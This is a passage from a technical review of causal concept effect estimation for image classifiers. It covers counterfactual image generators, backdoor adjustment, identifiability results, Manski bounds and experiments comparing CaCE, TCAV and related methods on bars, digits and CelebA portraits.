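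The middle row is arguably more realistic than the supposed truth, in which 60% of grey-haired young men would lose their grey hair as they got older. But that judgment relies on knowledge about hair that the photographs don't contain.

### What adjustment recovers

The models in the top two rows give the same overall averages. In the earlier example, the classifier for "old" adds 0.30 for an aged face and 0.40 for grey hair. Ageing all young men raises the share with grey hair from 20% to 40%, so the average total effect is $0.30 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 0.38$ under both models. But for men without grey hair, the average effect is 0.46 if hair colour is drawn separately at each age and 0.40 if grey hair never disappears. For men who already have grey hair, the effects are 0.06 and 0.30 respectively.

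Backdoor adjustment can recover the average of 0.38 from ordinary photographs if the researcher adjusts for the right concepts. *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the standard rule for choosing them. A set of concepts is sufficient if it contains nothing that the concept under study affects, and if it blocks every path in the graph from that concept to the image that starts with an arrow pointing into the concept. These paths carry the correlations that don't come from the concept's own effect.

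In the invented population, 60% of the old people are men, against 40% of the young, although age doesn't affect gender. Suppose the classifier also adds 0.20 for a man's face. Comparing all old people with all young people gives a difference of 0.42, of which 0.04 comes from the larger share of men among the old. Comparing old and young people of the same gender gives 0.38 for both men and women. Hair shouldn't be adjusted for as well, because age affects it and the adjustment would leave only the direct effect of age, which is 0.30.

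Even with pictures of every combination, the researcher needs a label for everything in the set, which is hard to get for photographs. The causal graph in the face example allows hidden causes to link age with unlabelled parts of the picture. For example, if the photographs of old people mostly came from older cameras and the classifier reacted to film grain, adjusting for gender would leave the effect of the grain in the estimate.

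Adjustment also doesn't recover every average a researcher might want. "Young men without grey hair" includes many people, but the average effect for this group could still be either 0.46 or 0.40, because age affects grey hair, which is used to define the group. The same problem arises when researchers average over only the images a classifier got wrong, if the concept under study affects the classifier's output. Such an average generally depends on how individual images would have changed, which researchers can't determine by collecting more photographs.

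### Why a correct graph is not enough

Even for grey hair, a labelled concept with a known cause, images and labels don't determine the answer for an individual. Unlabelled features add another difficulty. Suppose half of the young people and half of the old people are smiling, but the smiles are unlabelled. In one model, ageing a face leaves the smile alone. In another, ageing reverses it, so everyone who was smiling stops and everyone else starts. Half of each age group smiles in both models, so they produce the same photographs and labels. They also have the same causal graph.

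These two difficulties lead to the paper's main theorem, that no observed distribution and causal graph together determine the counterfactual distribution of images. The proof generalises the smile example. It takes an unlabelled visible feature, keeps it equally common for every combination of labels, and changes which individuals have it after the edit. The proof therefore requires at least one such feature, and any photograph has many, such as the pose or the background.

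A generator's training objective gives the same score to a model in which ageing reverses smiles, absurd as that is, and a model in which ageing leaves smiles unchanged. A generator may well change the pose or the background whenever it ages a face, and it will fit the data just as well if these features remain equally common in each age group.

Suppose a smile lowers the score for "old" by 0.10. If the generator reverses smiles when it ages a face, the measured effect of ageing will be 0.10 too low for a man who wasn't smiling and 0.10 too high for one who was. The average stays correct because as many people start smiling as stop. The theorem is a strong reason to distrust explanations of single photographs, but it doesn't rule out measuring the average effect (CaCE) when adjustment is possible.

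### Answers within bounds

Even when the data and the graph don't fix an answer, they can limit it. Let $x$ be the share of young men without grey hair who would have it when old, and $s$ the share of grey-haired young men who would keep it. Since 40% must be grey in old age,

$$0.8\,x + 0.2\,s = 0.4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = 0.5 - 0.25\,s.$$

Because $s$ can be anything from 0 to 1, $x$ lies between 0.25 and 0.5. For the classifier above, the effect of ageing on such a man is therefore between 0.40 and 0.50, if nothing else that matters to the classifier changes in the picture.

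The range is much narrower in CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the same calculation gives 0.179 to 0.181. The width of the range equals the odds of grey hair among the young, so a width of about 0.002 implies that only about one young person in 500 has it. Because $s$ describes so few people, its value has little effect on the result.

*Counterfactual Image Editing* turns such bounds into a standard for generators. The user chooses a "care set" of labelled features. A generator is counterfactually consistent for that set if it reproduces the observed distribution and its counterfactual probabilities for those features lie within the tightest bounds that the data and the graph allow. If the set contains only age and gender, a man must remain a man when the generator ages him, but his hair may change in any way. If the set also includes grey hair, the generator must give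 it to between 25% and 50% of the young men without it when it ages them. An editing tool that changes only age would give grey hair to none of them, so it doesn't meet the standard.

If the care set contains only the concept that the user edits, every generator that fits the data is consistent. For example, a generator that draws a car with every new bicycle would be consistent for {bicycle}. It would fail for {bicycle, car} if the graph has no arrow from bicycles to cars, because adding a bicycle must then leave the presence of a car unchanged.

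The paper proves that a generator is consistent if it follows the correct graph and fits the data perfectly, because the bounds are the lowest and highest answers that any such model can produce. The researchers build such a generator with a small neural network for each concept. Each network takes the concept's direct causes and some noise as input. Two concepts with a hidden common cause share part of their noise. A decoder then draws the picture. The program uses the same noise for the original and edited versions.

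The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, some with a horizontal bar at the top. Higher digits were more often red, though neither caused the other, and a higher digit made the bar less likely. When a red 3 with a bar is changed into a 6, the digit must stay red, and the bar must disappear with a probability of at least 0.66. A conditional autoencoder with only the digit as its label, the same kind of generator as in the original CaCE work, often changed the colour and seldom removed the bar. A generator designed to preserve colour and bars kept both, so it failed on the bar. The new generator's estimates were within the bounds. This supports the theorem in a case where the researchers knew the causal graph because they wrote it. On CelebA-HQ, a conditional autoencoder made some people smile when it opened their mouths and the new generator didn't, but there the researchers assumed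 the graph from common knowledge about faces.

If the graph is wrong, the generator's answers are consistent with an imaginary world instead of the real one. In the paper's example, the graph has age affecting gender, so a generator that follows it will change a person's gender when it changes their age. Researchers usually can't detect the mistake from the data, but they can at least compare the answers under several graphs.

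Many generators leave out hidden causes by assuming that every concept has its own independent noise, a condition that *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) calls Markovian. If age and gender are correlated in the photographs, such a generator can fit the data only by letting one affect the other. Changing a person's age in the generator then also changes their gender, or the reverse. The way someone selected the photographs can create such a correlation even when neither concept affects the other, so the assumption is a bad one for most image collections.

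Even a consistent generator can give any answer within the bounds and can change features outside the care set in any way. If the classifier responds to one of those features, the explanation can still be wrong.

### Guarantees with fewer labels

Labelling every feature that might matter is impractical, so Pan and Bareinboim later looked for guarantees that also cover unlabelled features. They show that a correct edit sets the requested concept to its new value, leaves everything the concept doesn't affect unchanged, and changes what it does affect by the right amount. If an edit changes the weather in a picture from sunny to rainy, the woman in it must keep her age and pose, but she may now need an umbrella. In their invented population, the probability that an old woman without an umbrella would have one in the rain is between 0.70 and 0.78.

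The theorem requires labels only for the edited concept and for a set of concepts that satisfies the backdoor rule, here the weather and the woman's age. It guarantees that the umbrella's probability falls within the bounds, even without umbrella labels, because the weather affects the umbrella directly and the umbrella's only other cause, age, doesn't depend on the weather. This guarantee doesn't extend to features further down the causal chain.

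The theorem applies only to generators without leakage, meaning that changing the requested concept has no influence on features it shouldn't affect. The researchers try to meet this condition by searching for suitable edits in Stable Diffusion XL, an existing text-to-image model, and they acknowledge that the search may not succeed. In their pictures of the woman in the rain, their method added an umbrella and kept the scene, while one competing method changed the woman and another left out the umbrella. But when they put a wolf in place of a carrot in front of a rabbit, the wolf came out far too small.

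Another way to get a definite answer is to change the classifier. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) prove in *From Black-box to Causal-box* that observational data never determine the counterfactual predictions of a classifier that works directly from pixels. In their example, two models rate a smiling man as attractive and agree on all the observed data. The first model's rating depends on the smile itself, while the second's depends on the hidden cause of the smile, which also influences the rest of the picture. If the man hadn't smiled, the rating would have dropped in the first model and stayed the same in the second.

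Classifiers that work from a list of labelled concepts can have the same problem. Suppose smiling raises the cheekbones and the classifier uses both. Its prediction for a man without his smile then depends on how high his cheekbones would have been, which is as uncertain as the grey hair. If the classifier uses only smiling and gender, one can switch off the smile, keep the gender and read off the prediction. Hwang and colleagues give a general rule for which features a classifier may use if a given question of this kind is to be answerable, and show that the restriction can reduce accuracy. Applying the rule requires knowing what the edited feature affects, but not the whole causal graph. The rule is useful to someone designing a classifier, but it can't be used to explain an existing one that works from pixels.

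### Assuming that the noise can be recovered

Some researchers get a definite answer for single pictures by making stronger assumptions about the noise. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) calls a mechanism bijective if, once the direct causes are fixed, each value of the noise corresponds to exactly one outcome and vice versa. Anyone who knew such a mechanism could work out the noise from a photograph and its labels, change a label, and compute the one picture that follows. Bijectivity is a much stronger assumption than the one in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, which requires the labelled concepts to be visible in the picture but doesn't require the noise to be recoverable.

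But the researcher has to learn the mechanism from data, and more than one bijective mechanism can fit. The answer is identifiable if all models that fit the data recover the same noise, apart from a relabelling that doesn't depend on the direct causes. In the smile example, the noise acts like a coin flip that decides who smiles. Both models are bijective because a person's age and whether they smile together determine how the coin fell. In one model, heads means a smile at every age, while in the other it means a smile for one age group and no smile for the other. The relabelling between the models depends on age, which violates the condition, so they give opposite answers.

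*The Causal Round Trip* (2025) states a theorem that would avoid this. According to the theorem, if the mechanism is invertible and a sufficiently powerful encoder produces a code that is statistically independent of the direct causes, the code is equivalent to the true noise. But independence alone isn't enough. The coin is fair, so it remains independent of age even if someone swaps heads and tails for one age group. The paper also argues that training favours simple functions, and a generator that leaves smiles alone is simpler than one that reverses them. That is plausible but not guaranteed, and likelihood training can also favour codes that mix several concepts.

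If a feature can be measured as a single number, a natural extra assumption gives a unique answer. Suppose hair greyness increases with the noise at every age. If a young man's hair is greyer than that of 70% of young people, it would then be greyer than that of 70% of old people if he were old. In the invented population, the greyest 40% of old people count as grey-haired, so he would be one of them. Men without grey hair make up the lower 80% of the young, and the quarter of them between the 60th and 80th percentiles would turn grey. This gives 0.25, the same answer as the model in which grey hair never disappears.

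The yes-or-no label "grey hair" can't have a bijective mechanism in this population. With age fixed, the noise could have only two values, one for grey hair and one for other hair. Their probabilities would have to be 20% and 80% to fit the young people, and 40% and 60% to fit the old, but the noise must have the same distribution at every age. Using the measured shade avoids this problem, but assuming that everyone keeps the same rank is a strong claim about how people age.

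For a whole photograph, the assumption usually fails because the picture doesn't contain enough information. A parked car hides what is behind it, so two different streets can give the same photograph, and nobody can tell from the pixels which street would appear without the car. A photograph of an empty street doesn't record what colour a bicycle there would have been. The assumption is more reasonable for changes such as brightening an image, where almost every original pixel can be recovered from the new one.

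In a diffusion model that runs without randomness, each picture corresponds to one noise pattern, which the program can recover. This is a property of the network, so it doesn't show that the noise pattern matches the causes of the real photograph. Rasal and colleagues, who use such a model, leave the question of identifiability to future work. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which presents a method for editing pictures with a text-to-image diffusion model, tests whether edits to glasses, smiles and mouths can be reversed, but acknowledges that good results don't guarantee the right counterfactual. For example, a generator that adds or removes a smile whenever it changes someone's age would still restore the original picture after making a young man old and then young again, because his smile would change twice.

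## Experiments in which the true effect is known

To find a concept's true effect, a researcher has to control how the images are made. A program can draw each picture twice, changing only one concept. The average difference between the classifier's two scores is the causal concept effect (CaCE), measured without using a generator. Goyal and colleagues made three collections of images this way and compared the true effects with their autoencoder's estimates. In all three, the generator received a label for the source of the correlation. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues published experiments that hid the source. Ordinary generators reproduced the correlation almost unchanged.

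### Bars, pasted objects and digits

Each picture in the simplest collection contains one bar. The classifier has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept is the bar's colour, red or green. Goyal and colleagues varied how often each colour appeared in each class and trained a new classifier for each combination. When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, the classifier used only orientation, so the true effect of colour was 0, but TCAV, which uses directions inside the network, gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0. When the proportions were 99% and 1%, the classifier used colour, and recolouring a bar changed the classifier's score for "horizontal" by 0.58 on average.

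For a more realistic collection, the researchers pasted one cut-out object onto photographs of rooms, always at the same size and in the same place, and varied how often it appeared in each kind of room. They chose bathrooms and showers because these scenes are easy to confuse. With scenes that were easy to tell apart, the classifier learned to ignore the object, so there was no effect to measure.

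| Images and concept | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, red | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars, red | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars, red | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 | 0.723 |
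| Rooms, pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 | 0.944 |

Dec-CaCE, which decodes random codes with the concept on and off, is always within about 0.06 of the true effect. ConExp, the plain difference between images with and without the concept, is too high by 0.10 to 0.50. For the bars, ConExp mostly measures how the researchers assembled the dataset. If the two classes are equally large, a perfect classifier that ignores colour would have a ConExp of 0.20, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.64 in the four versions, close to the values in the table.

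TCAV scores are shares of images, so their size isn't comparable with the other columns, but they should at least rise and fall with the true effect, and they hardly do. Without the 60% and 40% versions, the true effect ranges from 0.33 to 0.69, while the TCAV score stays between 0.94 and 1.00.

EncDec-CaCE, which starts from real images, does much worse than Dec-CaCE. It finds about half the effect in the most strongly correlated versions, and only 0.04 out of 0.39 in one version of the bars. The two methods would agree if the encoder and decoder were exact, so the gap must come from errors in the autoencoder. Goyal and colleagues don't explain the gap, but redrawing the original image may itself change the score. Researchers need EncDec-CaCE, though, to explain individual images or a classifier's mistakes.

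The third collection contains handwritten digits in colour. Each digit has a typical colour, and the program varies the colour of each image around it. When the variation is small, colour predicts the digit well. The concept is whichever of 13 named colours is nearest to the image's colour, and the effect is the average absolute change in the classifier's ten probabilities when the colour changes. The effect can't exceed 0.2, because the largest possible change moves all the probability from one digit to another, which changes two of the ten probabilities by 1 each.

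At the smallest spread, the true effect was 0.094, and Dec-CaCE gave 0.097, EncDec-CaCE 0.099 and ConExp 0.154. At the largest spread, these values were 0.058, 0.061, 0.062 and 0.118. Both autoencoder estimates came within 0.005 of the truth across all seven spreads, so EncDec-CaCE doesn't always fall short. Improving the generator by building its encoder from convolutional layers, which suit images, instead of fully connected layers brought the estimates 8% to 49% closer to the truth.

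These results are good, but they concern an easy form of the problem. The generator receives the class label, which accounts for the whole correlation, so a perfectly fitted generator would give the right answer. The experiments therefore test whether a real autoencoder can fit well enough. This was uncertain because when 99% of the horizontal bars are red, the autoencoder has few green ones to learn from.

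These experiments don't test whether the generator adds a car when someone asks for a bicycle, because none of the collections contains an unlabelled concept correlated with the labelled one. The argument for perfectly fitted generators implies that if the generator for the bars had received only the colour label, its estimate would have approached ConExp, which is 1.00 where the true effect is 0.58. Researchers could use the rooms to test for leakage by pasting in two objects that usually appear together, labelling only one, and training a classifier that responds to the other.

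### Portraits with a generator as the reference

Goyal and colleagues also tested a classifier that sorts the celebrity portraits in CelebA into men and women. They selected the training portraits so that blonde hair was more common among the women. Nobody can rephotograph these people with different hair, so the true effect is unknown. As a substitute, the researchers used StarGAN to edit the hair colour in the test portraits and averaged the resulting changes in the classifier's score.

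When 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blonde, StarGAN gave an effect of 0.523, compared with 0.585 for Dec-CaCE, 0.513 for EncDec-CaCE and 0.752 for ConExp. When the proportions were 60% and 40%, StarGAN gave 0.049, compared with 0.057 for Dec-CaCE, 0.050 for EncDec-CaCE and 0.152 for ConExp. EncDec-CaCE was within 0.01 of StarGAN in all five versions.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. StarGAN also learned from photographs, and Goyal and colleagues chose it because it produces realistic blonde hair, but a realistic picture can still have changed in other ways. If both generators add makeup when they turn hair blonde, and the classifier responds to makeup, both will overstate the effect of hair colour and still agree.

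The researchers also calculated the StarGAN reference value with the EncDec-CaCE formula on the test portraits, so the two methods share more than their training data. That formula often gave much too low a value with the bars and the rooms. If it did so here too, the reference is too low, and Dec-CaCE, which gave a higher value in every version, may be closer to the truth.

Two portraits with eyeglasses illustrate the method on single images. One classifier was trained on images in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave a test portrait a score of 0.88 for "woman", and 0.40 after the autoencoder had removed the glasses. For a classifier trained on images in which the figures were 60% and 40%, removing the glasses from another portrait lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.92. The larger drop for the first classifier is plausible, but Goyal and colleagues had no reference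 value for eyeglasses, and the difference between 0.88 and 0.40 could include the effect of anything else that changed in the redrawn face.

### Hiding the cause of the correlation

Chen and colleagues built the harder test, in which generators receive one label and an unlabelled cause makes the labelled concept vary with something else in the picture.

One collection shows the digits 0 and 1 on a green or blue background. For each picture, the program tosses a hidden coin that lands heads 40% of the time. A 0 gets a blue background if the coin lands heads, and a 1 gets one if it lands tails. If the digit is set independently of the coin, 40% of the 0s and 60% of the 1s therefore have blue backgrounds. But in the collection, the coin also influences which digit appears. The digit is a 1 in 70% of cases after tails and 30% after heads. Most 1s therefore come from tails and most 0s from heads,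 so 78% of the 1s and 61% of the 0s have a blue background.

The other collection uses CelebA portraits. The labelled concept is "young", the outcome is heavy makeup, and the hidden cause is the CelebA attribute "attractive". The researchers sampled the portraits so that 90% of the people with this attribute are young, but only 10% of the others are. The true values come from a comparison set in which youth doesn't depend on the hidden attribute. These values are correct for the process the researchers designed, but they don't measure how anyone's use of makeup changes with age.

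The table gives the share of pictures with a blue background or heavy makeup. The graph-based generator comes from *Counterfactual Image Editing* and can represent hidden causes.

| | Blue, digit set to 0 | Blue, digit set to 1 | Difference | Makeup, set to not young | Makeup, set to young | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.33 | 0.46 | +0.13 |
| Share in the training data | 0.61 | 0.78 | +0.17 | 0.46 | 0.31 | −0.15 |
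| Autoencoder | 0.61 | 0.81 | +0.20 | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| Generator trained against a second network | 0.61 | 0.79 | +0.18 | 0.41 | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| Diffusion model | 0.58 | 0.77 | +0.19 | 0.51 | 0.35 | −0.16 |
| Graph-based generator | 0.58 | 0.62 | +0.04 | 0.49 | 0.48 | −0.01 |

Chen and colleagues don't study a classifier, but one is easy to add. If a classifier detects heavy makeup perfectly, its average score equals the share of pictures with makeup, so the differences in the table are CaCE values for "young". The true effect is +0.13, but a researcher who used the autoencoder or the diffusion model would report −0.16 and conclude that looking young lowers the makeup score. Every generator in the table gives the wrong sign, although the graph-based one's estimate is close to zero.

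On the digits, by contrast, the three ordinary generators get the difference almost exactly right but both probabilities badly wrong. The errors cancel by luck, because the hidden coin raises the share of blue backgrounds by about 0.2 for both digits. The graph-based generator is much closer to the truth for the digit 1, but its estimate of the difference between the digits is only a fifth of the true value. Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, warn that an average effect can be right when both of the averages behind it are wrong, and they judge methods on each average separately. In their discussion, Chen and colleagues describe the autoencoder's two estimates for the digits as nearly identical, but their results list them as 0.61 and 0.81.

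A third experiment used chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the labelled concept and the patient's age and the direction of the X-ray beam as hidden causes. The researchers compared only how closely the generated images resembled an unconfounded collection. Their method came closer than the autoencoder or the graph-based generator, but this doesn't show how accurately any of them would measure an effect.

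### What the data allow without assumptions

In 1990, Charles Manski published a simple answer to how large the error could be if nobody knows the hidden cause. In the earlier example of the perfect bicycle classifier, half the photographs contain cars, and bicycles appear in 90% of the photographs with a car and 10% of those without. What would the average bicycle score be if every photograph contained a car?

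The half that has cars averages 0.9 and contributes 0.45 to the overall average. Nobody has seen the other half with cars added. Without assumptions, its average could be anything from 0 to 1, so it contributes between 0 and 0.5. The overall average with cars everywhere therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.95. The same reasoning gives 0.05 to 0.55 with all cars removed. The effect of a car is then between −0.10 and 0.90. This range includes both the true value of 0 and the misleading ConExp of 0.80.

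For a concept $X$ and a yes-or-no outcome $Y$, the Manski bounds are

$$P(Y=1, X=x) \;\le\; P(Y=1 \mid do(X=x)) \;\le\; P(Y=1, X=x) + P(X \neq x).$$

The lower bound assumes that the outcome would be absent from every picture whose concept had to be changed, and the upper bound assumes it would be present in all of them. In the digit experiment, 28% of all pictures show a 0 on blue, and 54% show a 1 on any background. If every digit were set to 0, the share of pictures with a blue background would therefore be between 0.28 and 0.82. For the digit 1, the range is 0.42 to 0.88. Chen and colleagues report ranges for makeup of 0.26 to 0.73 with everyone set to "not young" and 0.14 to 0.67 with everyone set to "young".

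Subtracting these ranges gives an effect between −0.40 and +0.60 for the digits, and between −0.59 and +0.41 for the portraits. Both ranges are 1 wide, as they always are for a concept that is either present or absent, because $P(X \neq 1)$ and $P(X \neq 0)$ add up to 1. The range always includes 0, since a hidden cause could have produced the whole correlation. Without further assumptions, photographs and labels can therefore halve the range of possible effects, which would otherwise run from −1 to +1, but they never determine the sign of the effect.

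### Several models that fit the same images

A trained generator produces one estimate within the bounds, and retraining it may not reveal the other possible values. When Chen and colleagues retrained the graph-based generator from different random starting points, its estimates for the digit 0 ranged only from 0.57 to 0.60, although the bounds are 0.28 and 0.82 and the true value is 0.40. Close agreement between repeated runs is therefore no evidence that the estimate is right.

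Their own method, CauVaDE (causal variational deep embedding), is meant to produce a variety of answers. It is an autoencoder that sorts images into clusters, eight in the main experiments, and treats the cluster as the hidden cause. Each cluster has its own bell-shaped distribution of codes. To make a picture for $do(\text{young})$, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a cluster in proportion to how common the cluster is overall, whatever label the user requested.
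2. It draws a code from that cluster.
3. It decodes the code together with the label "young".

This keeps the mix of clusters the same for both labels, so if the clusters match the hidden cause, the correlation disappears. The researchers prove that a hidden cause with a finite number of values can approximate any other hidden cause as closely as one likes. The proof requires, among other things, that small changes in the concepts change the picture only slightly.

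The clusters don't have to match the real hidden cause, however, because many different divisions fit the images. To move between them, the researchers train the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = D - \gamma H.$$

Here $D$ mostly measures how badly the model reproduces the images and predicts their labels. $H$ is the entropy of the cluster assignment, which is high when the model spreads an image's probability across several clusters. The researcher chooses the weight $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$ only $D$ matters, and a larger $\gamma$ rewards the model for leaving the hidden cause more uncertain.

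This can change the answer with little loss of fit because the best-fitting model is at a minimum of $D$, where small changes to the model barely affect $D$. Chen and colleagues prove that for small weights the loss of fit grows with $\gamma^2$, while the change in the generated images grows with $\gamma$. Halving the weight therefore halves the change in the images but cuts the loss of fit to a quarter. The theorem assumes that $D$ curves upward in every direction from the minimum and that the step changes the images. It covers only weights near zero, whereas the experiments use weights up to 100, so the researchers have to check the fit of each trained model.

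| Entropy weight | Blue, digit set to 0 | Blue, digit set to 1 | Difference | Makeup, set to not young | Makeup, set to young | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.61 | +0.04 | 0.42 | 0.44 | +0.02 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.56 | +0.02 | 0.57 | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.54 | +0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.83 | +0.11 | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| True value | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.33 | 0.46 | +0.13 |

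All the estimates lie within the Manski bounds and vary far more than estimates from repeated training, but they leave out large parts of the range between the bounds. None of the four models gives an estimate as low as the true 0.40 for the digit 0, or the true 0.33 for people who aren't young. All four underestimate the effect in both collections, so taking the spread of their estimates as the range of possible effects would have excluded the true effect both times.

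The fit can't be used to tell which model is right either. For the digits, the error in reproducing the images is almost the same at all four weights. The researchers also compared each model's predicted shares of the four combinations of digit and background with the real ones. The typical error was 0.052 at a weight of 0 and 0.008 at a weight of 100. By that standard, the model with a weight of 100 is the best of the four, yet its two probabilities are the furthest from the truth. The difference between them, 0.11, is the closest to the true difference, but again this is luck, because both probabilities are too high. Chen and colleagues caution that the weight doesn't measure the strength of the hidden confounding, and that the method doesn't guarantee the right answer or the full range.

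The result also depends on the number of clusters. With two clusters, which matches the two sides of the hidden coin, half of the estimates fell outside the Manski bounds, so those models can't have fitted the data properly. With four clusters, the estimates within the bounds for the digit 0 ranged from 0.39 to 0.74, which barely includes the true value. With six, they ranged from 0.59 to 0.81, all well above it.

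Lying within the bounds is a weak test in any case. In an extended version with four digits and three background colours, the true share of blue backgrounds is 0.54, 0.28, 0.18 or 0.32, depending on the digit. With an entropy weight of 1, CauVaDE predicted 0.25, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25. These predictions were all within the bounds, but they missed almost all of the digit's effect.

CauVaDE is still useful as a warning. If a few models fit the photographs about equally well but give opposite signs for an effect, as they do for makeup, a researcher shouldn't report the sign. Agreement among the models would be only weak evidence that the sign is correct.

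### Inferring the hidden cause from the picture

Another approach, which seems well suited to image classifiers, is to infer the missing labels from the images and then adjust for them. A classifier's score depends only on the pixels, so an unlabelled concept can distort the measured effect only if it leaves a trace in the image. By contrast, a hidden cause of a patient's recovery may leave no trace in the hospital's records.

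But the researcher can't adjust for the whole picture. Adjustment compares images that agree on everything except the concept, and two images with the same pixels also agree on the concept and get the same score. Goyal and colleagues make this point, noting that the pixels come causally after the concepts. The researcher needs a summary of the picture that keeps the asphalt but leaves out the car. For a total effect, the summary must also leave out whatever the concept affects, but the pixels don't show which features are causes and which are consequences.

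*Identifiable Estimation of Causal Concept Effects under Visual Latent Confounding* (probably an ICLR 2026 workshop paper) presents a method of this kind called UnCoVAEr. An autoencoder learns a representation of the unlabelled confounders from the images, using the labelled concepts and the outcome to help separate the confounders from the rest of the picture. The paper proves that under "standard assumptions" this representation is sufficient for backdoor adjustment. In tests on handwritten digits and CelebA portraits, UnCoVAEr had smaller errors than methods that adjust for ordinary image features, methods that generate counterfactual images, and earlier methods that infer hidden variables.

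The value of this guarantee depends on the assumptions, and the history of an earlier method, the causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE) from 2017, gives reason for caution. Suppose a doctor wants to know the effect of a drug on recovery, and general health influences both who gets the drug and who recovers. Nobody recorded general health, but the files contain rough indications of it, such as blood pressure and weight, which statisticians call proxies. CEVAE learns a code from which it can predict the proxies, the treatment and the outcome, then applies backdoor adjustment as if the code were the recorded confounder. Deshpande, Wang and colleagues extended the idea to images and text, which they treat as proxies for unrecorded confounders.

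The original justification for CEVAE was a theorem that the estimate is correct if the model recovers the joint distribution of the hidden cause and everything else. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) objects that this assumes an answer to the open question, which was whether an autoencoder can find the hidden cause. Adjusting for the cause once it is known is routine. Earlier proofs that one can adjust for a hidden cause required two proxies with a very specific structure.

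Rissanen and Marttinen tested CEVAE on invented data for which they knew the true effect and a correct method of calculating it. In the simplest case, where the hidden cause has a bell-shaped distribution and all relations are linear, they prove that a linear CEVAE with a single hidden number finds the right effect, given unlimited data and perfect training. Versions with neural networks and more hidden numbers also approached the truth, though more slowly. But three small changes to the data caused trouble:

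- **The hidden cause had two values.** CEVAE still assumed a bell-shaped distribution. Its estimates were reasonable, but they stopped improving before they reached the truth, while the correct method became more accurate with more data. A version of CEVAE with a two-valued hidden cause could get the right answer, though its training sometimes got stuck.
- **The proxies contained irrelevant noise.** A model with a single hidden number used it to describe the noise, because the noise accounted for most of the variation. A second number solved the problem.
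- **Each proxy appeared twice.** Here the researchers prove that a model with two hidden numbers can improve its training score without limit while its estimate approaches the one obtained by adjusting for the proxies directly. That estimate is wrong, because the proxies are only rough indications of the hidden cause.

The repeated proxies are the most worrying case for images. Duplicating a proxy doubles the reward for reproducing it, so the model learns mostly to describe the proxies rather than what they have in common. An image has thousands of pixels, many nearly identical to their neighbours, but only one concept label and one score. Rissanen and Marttinen expect the same problem with any complicated set of proxies. If it occurred when explaining a classifier, the code would describe the whole picture. Because the picture determines the score, the measured effect of every concept would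 then shrink toward 0.

Images also violate another CEVAE assumption, that the treatment doesn't affect the proxies. A drug given today can't change yesterday's blood pressure, but adding a car to a scene changes the pixels. The choice of causal graph therefore matters. Rissanen and Marttinen cite an earlier result that the same observed data can imply two completely different effects, depending on whether one treats the recorded variables as the confounders themselves or as proxies for a hidden one.

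None of this refutes UnCoVAEr, which was designed for images and uses the concept labels differently. Chen and colleagues confirm that extra observations can make hidden variables recoverable, but only if the model and the distribution of the hidden variables given those observations have a suitable form. A researcher with ordinary photographs usually can't check this, because nobody has observed the hidden variables. In the two-valued case, assuming the wrong shape for the distribution was enough to cause errors, even though the causal graph was correct and the data were plentiful.

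*Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models* (2024) states such assumptions precisely. Like CauVaDE, it considers a hidden cause with a limited number of values. It also assumes that the hidden variables form a separate bell-shaped cloud for each value, and that the function turning them into observations consists of linear pieces. The clouds then leave a recognisable pattern in the data that researchers can use to adjust for the hidden cause. CauVaDE uses similar clusters, but only as a flexible approximation of the real hidden cause, so it produces a set of candidate answers instead of one. A researcher gets a single answer only by accepting the stronger assumptions, and there is rarely a reason to think they hold for street scenes or faces.

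## Generators trained on deliberately correlated concepts

Some researchers study leakage without a classifier to explain. They set the correlation between two concepts in the training pictures, train a generator on those pictures, and check whether it can change one concept without changing the other. This shows how leakage grows with the correlation in the data and which changes to training reduce it, but it doesn't give a causal concept effect.

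### Correlation in the latent code

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 autoencoders to test the then-common hope that an autoencoder trained without labels would learn a latent code in which each number controls one feature of the picture, such as an object's size. Researchers call such a code disentangled, and they call a code entangled if one number changes several features. Most tests had used simple pictures whose features varied independently, but real features are often correlated. For example, tall people tend to have long feet.

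The researchers took three standard collections of such pictures and made two features rise together. In one version, large objects mostly appeared at large viewing angles. They drew each pair of values $c_1$ and $c_2$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_1 - \alpha c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ puts the two features on the same scale and $\sigma$ sets how far a picture may stray from the line on which they match. A smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. On each version of the data they trained 180 models, using six kinds of autoencoder whose extra penalties were meant to keep the code disentangled.

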